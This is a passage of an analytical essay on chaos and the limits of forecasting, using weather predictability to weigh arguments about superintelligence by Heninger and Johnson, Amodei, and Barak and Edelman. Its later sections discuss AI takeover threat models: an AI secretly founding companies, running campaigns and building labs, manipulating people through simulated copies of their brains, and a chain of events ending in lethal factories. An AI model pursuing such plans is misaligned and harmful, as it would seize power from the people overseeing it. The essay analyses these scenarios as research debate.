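In every chaotic system, errors multiply, so each time a forecast is extended by the same amount, the starting error must shrink by at least the same factor. Detailed forecasts tend to fail before forecasts of slowly changing quantities, such as the temperature of the Pacific, or of probabilities, such as the odds of Mercury's possible future orbits.

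The finite limit that comes from small eddies is less common. Other turbulent fluids, such as the ocean, should have a similar limit for their own eddies, but the planets and Gilpin's simulated systems do not have one. Pinball's limit comes instead from quantum uncertainty, which sets a smallest possible starting error. If that error were a thousand times smaller, the forecast would gain about four bounces, whereas a similar reduction in the smallest errors would add almost nothing to a two-week weather forecast.

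Weather forecasters also have unusually good information. They know the main equations, receive hundreds of millions of observations a day and can check every forecast within days. An ecologist may have one uncertain count of a fish population each year and no reliable equations. The rules governing the population may also change as fishing or the climate changes. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos became less accurate when they made a system's rules drift. A fish population could therefore be less chaotic than the atmosphere but harder to predict in practice.

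## What does the weather record imply for a far more intelligent forecaster?

If the usual two-week estimate is right, a far more intelligent forecaster could extend useful weather forecasts by about five days. It might achieve half of that gain or more through better models and better use of existing observations, much sooner than human researchers would. The rest requires more accurate measurements of the atmosphere, and someone has to build and launch the instruments. Several writers on advanced AI argue that chaos also limits how well any intelligence could plan in human affairs. The weather record supports their view that chaos limits forecasting, but nobody has shown that human affairs amplify errors as the atmosphere does.

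### The argument from chaos to limits on AI

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. It considers an AI that has unlimited computing power and memory but still has to obey the laws of physics. Any limit on such an AI also applies to every weaker one.

They call the gap between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". It is small for tic-tac-toe because people already play almost perfectly. It can also be small because a task is so hard that even the best possible performance is poor, which they call a low ceiling. They argue that chaos allows us to prove that some predictions have a low ceiling:

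1. Every forecast starts with some error, because instruments have finite precision, calculations are approximate and outside forces disturb the system.
2. In a chaotic system this error grows exponentially.
3. Reducing the starting error therefore brings only logarithmic returns.
4. Thermal motion and quantum uncertainty leave an error that no intelligence can remove, so beyond some point nobody can make a reliable prediction.

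In a chaotic system, knowing the present approximately does not let anyone predict the distant future even approximately. Heninger and Johnson present this as a reply to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the whole future.

Weather is their classic example, but they treat today's forecast range as if it were the limit. They write that after about ten days simulations become useless and do worse than historical averages. That is roughly true of a single forecast today, but ensembles still beat historical averages in the third week. An argument about unlimited intelligence should use the intrinsic limit of predictability, which is several days longer than today's range. In a footnote, they guess that forecasts have improved steadily because computing power grew exponentially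 while the problem became exponentially harder. The record broadly supports this, though satellites and better methods also contributed.

The two-week limit on weather prediction is an estimate from experiments with imperfect models, and it has not been proved. A proof that a system is chaotic shows that errors grow, but not how soon they matter. Heninger could calculate a limit of about 12 bounces for an idealized pinball table because the table is much simpler than the atmosphere.

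Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that is otherwise optimistic about AI. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five factors that would still limit it, one of which is that some systems are inherently unpredictable. Because of the same exponential growth of errors, he writes, even this AI could see "only marginally further ahead" in a typical chaotic system than today's people and computers.

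Another of Amodei's factors is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically unless it sped up the building of a larger accelerator. But he thinks many more talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology come at least ten times faster, so he does not treat the limit on forecasting chaotic systems as a limit on science in general.

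### From forecasts to strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the argument to long-term planning. They accept that future AI may process information far better than people do, but argue that events become more uncertain the further ahead a planner looks, until even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Their example is the weather, where complex models lose their advantage over simple ones at long lead times.

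Barak and Edelman conclude that AI would have a large advantage over people in engineering but little or none in running a company or a country. To take control from humanity, an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who have powerful AI tools for short-term tasks. If long-range planning brings little benefit, Barak and Edelman expect the AI to have no decisive advantage in that contest.

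Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7, mayors 0.6, and heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about 3 standard deviations above average.

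These data are weak evidence about the returns to intelligence in an AI. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, and leaders of larger companies scored higher. All these groups lie within a narrow human range. Companies also need other qualities in a leader, so they may pass over the cleverest candidates.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page also by Heninger and Johnson, makes this last objection, with charisma as its example. It adds that how far ahead a forecast looks is a poor measure of its difficulty unless one also considers how chaotic the system is. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead more reliably than meteorologists can predict rain in two weeks. The page also points out that a good rule of thumb may take great skill to find. Chaos lowers the benefit of extra intelligence,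 but the best performance may still require a great deal of it. Heninger and Johnson therefore think Barak and Edelman show that an AI's advantage may be smaller than expected, but not that it would be close to zero. They doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

### What chaos in the brain would rule out

AI Impacts finds that chaos most affects two groups of AI safety arguments, those about how much room there is to improve on human intelligence and those about whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave like a particular person's brain. Where neurons behave chaotically, their Lyapunov time is typically less than a second, according to the same page. So even a nearly perfect copy would soon differ from the original in the details that depend on those neurons.

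If those details matter for behaviour, an AI could not reliably manipulate someone by trying thousands of messages on a simulated copy and choosing the one that worked. Threats that depend on simulating exact copies of a person would be less credible. Brain emulation would also be harder, which would weaken the argument that human-level AI must be possible because one could always copy a brain.

But manipulating someone does not require simulating their brain. People already influence one another with rules of thumb about what others want and fear, and an AI might learn better ones. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable, because parts of the brain are not chaotic at a given moment and some chaotic activity has stable statistics. It says it has not yet made the obvious check of how far people have managed to brainwash each other.

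### Do dangerous plans need long forecasts?

AI Impacts also describes a story about AI that chaos does make implausible. In the story, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a chain of events too complex for any person to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could predict such a chain, because chaotic events would disrupt it at many points. But AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on this story, and that it could not find a written example.

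More ordinary plans need much less foresight. Barak and Edelman mention an AI that sets up companies to raise money, runs political campaigns and builds laboratories in secret. It would have to judge people and markets well, but it could start ten companies and expect seven to fail, so it would not need to predict exactly what happens on a particular day months ahead.

In the LessWrong comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, Heninger apparently suggested that the limits on prediction matter more for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, than for other kinds of AI. Another commenter answered that someone with a trustworthy oracle could ask it for plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable events. An AI that acts in the world can also correct its course as events unfold, so it may need only short forecasts.

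A LessWrong commenter raises a different objection, that the essay mixes the claim that a superintelligence could not do everything with the claim that it would not be far ahead of people. The commenter accepts only the first. In the commenter's example, an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each working at 100 times human speed, could not know everything but would far surpass humanity at most tasks. The objection is logically right, because a limit on pinball forecasts does not stop computers from surpassing people at other tasks, such as chess, where the best computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

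A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay made the related point that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage. To rule this out, Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists, but their evidence is about what happens on average. Forecasters can predict some storms, such as Hurricane Sandy, much further ahead than they can predict most others. A good planner could likewise look for predictable situations and avoid the rest.

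These replies weaken the step from forecasting to power, but not the claim about forecasting. One LessWrong commenter disputed that claim too, suggesting that chaos may describe only the observer and that a superintelligence might predict systems that seem chaotic to us. This is mostly wrong for the weather, because a better observer starts with a smaller error but the atmosphere determines how quickly that error grows.

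### Five more days of weather

A single forecast of the large-scale weather is now useful for eight to ten days, and the usual estimate of the limit is 14 or 15. That leaves about five days to gain, which would take five decades at the historical rate of one day per decade. If each day still came with a 50- to 100-fold increase in computing, all five would come with an increase of 300 million to 10 billion times. But that ratio is not fixed, since machine-learning models gained up to a day while using far less computing per forecast. A superintelligence might therefore need much less than 50 years to reach the limit, but it could not go past it.

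Five more days would lengthen today's forecasts by about half, which is more than Amodei's word "marginally" suggests. Most of the extra skill would come at certain lead times. The table compares a forecaster whose forecasts are useful for 9 days with one whose forecasts are useful for 14. It assumes that both forecasters' errors follow the curve Lorenz fitted in 1982, in which small errors double every 2.4 days.

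| Lead time (days) | Anomaly correlation, useful range of 9 days | Anomaly correlation, useful range of 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The better forecaster's lead grows from 0.05 on day 3 to about 0.4 on day 12, then shrinks to 0.13 on day 20 and almost nothing on day 30. This supports Barak and Edelman's claim that superior skill eventually stops helping. But the lead is largest where the weaker forecaster has little useful information left. An energy trader who knew about next week's cold spells five days before anyone else could make a lot of money, even though no one could predict the weather a month ahead.

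The five-day estimate applies to day-to-day weather. Nobody knows how accurate probability forecasts three to six weeks ahead can become, and machine learning has already brought large relative gains there. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system and might find patterns that we have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change chaotically, which makes even the probabilities unpredictable.

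### What intelligence could speed up

The remaining five days depend partly on research and partly on instruments. A rough division, using the experiments with ECMWF's 9 km model, looks like this:

| Improvement | What it mainly requires | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly perfect model, started from today's analyses | Research and computing power | 1–2 days |
| Better analyses from today's observations | Research and computing power | 1–2 days |
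| Starting errors cut to a tenth of today's | Better and more numerous instruments | Another 2–3 days |
| Starting errors far below a tenth of today's | Measurements of clouds and small eddies all over the world | Between hours and 3 days |

The first row is based on twin experiments, in which model runs that differ only by today's starting errors resemble each other for about 10 days. A perfect model would therefore forecast the real weather for about that long, a day or two longer than most single forecasts last now. A more intelligent researcher could start improving the model immediately, because changes can be tested on past weather.

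Better models would also improve the starting state through data assimilation. Suppose that all the observations in a 12-hour window would together determine the state with a typical error o. Suppose also that errors in the analysis double every 2.4 days and that the model adds its own error m during each window. If all these errors are independent, the analysis error a settles at the value that satisfies

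1/a² = 1/(1.33a² + m²) + 1/o²

The term in brackets is the squared error of the short forecast. If the model's error is as large as the observations' (m = o), the analysis error settles at 0.81 o. With a perfect model (m = 0), it settles at 0.50 o. Perfecting the model thus cuts the forecast's starting error by 38%, which extends the forecast by about a day and a half, according to the same experiments. After that, the analysis error stays at half the observation error however intelligent the forecaster is, so only better observations can reduce it further.

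The value of m is an assumption, but the gain is similar in size to the two days that modern methods added to forecasts from the observations of 1950 to 1970. Today's forecasters already use their data much better than forecasters did then, so there may be less room for improvement.

Forecasters would need much more information about the atmosphere to cut today's starting error to a tenth. Averaging n independent measurements reduces their error by a factor of √n, so a tenfold reduction by averaging alone takes 100 times as many measurements. For ECMWF, that would mean processing about 80 billion observations a day instead of 800 million.

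Choosing carefully what to measure could lower that number considerably. An AI could identify gaps, such as the shortage of wind measurements in the tropics, and design cheaper instruments to fill them. Amodei expects intelligence to get around data shortages over time by helping to build the tools that collect data. Factories would still have to make the instruments, and rockets, ships or balloons would have to carry them, though these steps could also become faster.

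Some past delays would have been much easier to shorten. Researchers needed about two decades to make good use of satellite data over the southern oceans, and a more intelligent forecaster might have saved much of that time without new satellites.

Testing is another limit. A two-week forecast takes two weeks to check, and researchers need many forecasts to tell a real improvement from luck. They can save time by testing on past weather, but the well-observed record is short enough for large neural networks to overfit it. An AI that learned from physical laws as well as past examples would depend less on the length of the record.

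Even if AI made research much faster, the time needed to build new instruments could limit progress in forecasting. Suppose that three of the five days depend on research and two on new instruments, and that each day would take a decade at the old pace. If AI made only the research ten times faster, the first three days would take three years and the other two would still take 20, so the total would fall from 50 years to 23. Making research a thousand times faster would reduce the total only to about 20 years. These figures are not predictions, because the real steps would overlap and AI might also speed up the building of instruments.

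### What changes if the limit is nearer 30 days?

The GraphCast experiments might suggest that the true limit is 30 days, although they used hindsight. If so, forecasts could still gain about 20 days, which would take two centuries at the old pace, and the ceiling argument would be much weaker for weather.

Reaching that ceiling would still require far more accurate starting states. The table shows what 20 extra days would take if errors kept doubling at a fixed rate, with no faster growth in small eddies:

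| Doubling time | Cut in the starting error | Independent measurements needed if only averaging helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 days | About 320 times | 100,000 times as many |
| 1.5 days | About 10,000 times | 100 million times as many |
| 1 day | About 1 million times | 1 trillion times as many |

Errors in GraphCast itself doubled about once a day, as in the last row. So even if the GraphCast results are right about the limit, they suggest that a forecaster would need extraordinarily accurate measurements to reach it. Better models and better use of existing data would still extend forecasts by only a few days.

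Where the limit lies therefore affects the value of better sensing more than the value of greater intelligence. If the limit is two weeks, instruments much more than ten times as accurate as today's would bring little benefit for forecasts of large-scale weather. If it is 30 days, better instruments could keep extending forecasts for a long time, although each extra day would require another large improvement in accuracy.

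A far more intelligent forecaster could predict much further ahead if errors in the real atmosphere grew more slowly than models suggest. If errors doubled every five days, cutting the starting error 16-fold would extend forecasts by 20 days. But Lorenz estimated from weather records that errors double in less than three days, so such slow growth is unlikely for errors of the size forecasters deal with today.

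### How far do human affairs resemble the weather?

In several ways, human affairs should be harder to forecast than the weather. Meteorologists have reliable equations, dense observations and quick feedback. Nobody has comparable equations for an election or a war. Many of the relevant facts are in people's heads or in secret documents, and a forecaster of rare events may wait years for enough outcomes to learn from. If weather forecasts have gained only a day of lead time per decade under such good conditions, political forecasts might improve more slowly still, even with greater intelligence.

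People also react to forecasts, unlike the atmosphere. AI Impacts suggests that markets are better described as anti-inductive than chaotic, because traders look for patterns and act on them until the patterns disappear. An AI that discovered a profitable pattern could use it for a while, but other traders, perhaps with their own AI, would compete the advantage away.

More data might help more than the comparison with chaos suggests. Amodei suspects that the economy resembles a chaotic system too complex for anyone to manage centrally. He also reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to know enough to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could. If so, the economy has been unpredictable partly because information was scattered, and better sensing can bring that information together.

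Many human affairs are also more regular than the weather. Shops get busy before Christmas, most employees come to work on Monday, and governments publish their budgets in advance. Laws, contracts and habits often correct small disturbances, while nothing similar corrects an error in a weather map. If a bus driver is ill, for example, the company sends another one, and by the evening the timetable is back to normal.

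People design their surroundings to be less chaotic. AI Impacts notes that traffic can become chaotic and that city planners try to keep it flowing smoothly. It suggests that any intelligent planner would tend to reduce chaos, because planning is easier in a predictable world. An AI with enough influence might likewise find it easier to make events predictable than to predict them as they are.

No one has therefore proved that small errors in our knowledge of society grow the way errors in the atmosphere do. Barak and Edelman say the systems they have in mind need not meet the formal definition of chaos, although their argument depends on sensitivity to starting conditions. AI Impacts acknowledges that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables. Errors grow rapidly in neurons, but this does not prove that they do so in society, because small-scale disorder can average out, as much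 of it does in El Niño.

Some historical events probably depended on small accidents, such as a close election or a bullet that narrowly missed, but these cases do not show that most of society behaves this way. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of intermediate difficulty, where effort improves forecasts most. Simple rules are enough for the easiest questions, and on the hardest ones even sophisticated methods do no better than guessing. This suggests that useful forecasts of human affairs also have a limited range, which varies greatly from one question to another.

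The biggest gap in the analogy with weather is that nobody has measured how far ahead human affairs can be predicted. Twin experiments suggest that today's weather forecasts already reach about two-thirds as far ahead as is possible. No model of a society is good enough for a similar test, and history cannot be rerun. Poor political forecasts could mean that politics is inherently unpredictable, in which case greater intelligence would help little. They could also mean that people are bad at predicting it, and then greater intelligence might help a great deal.
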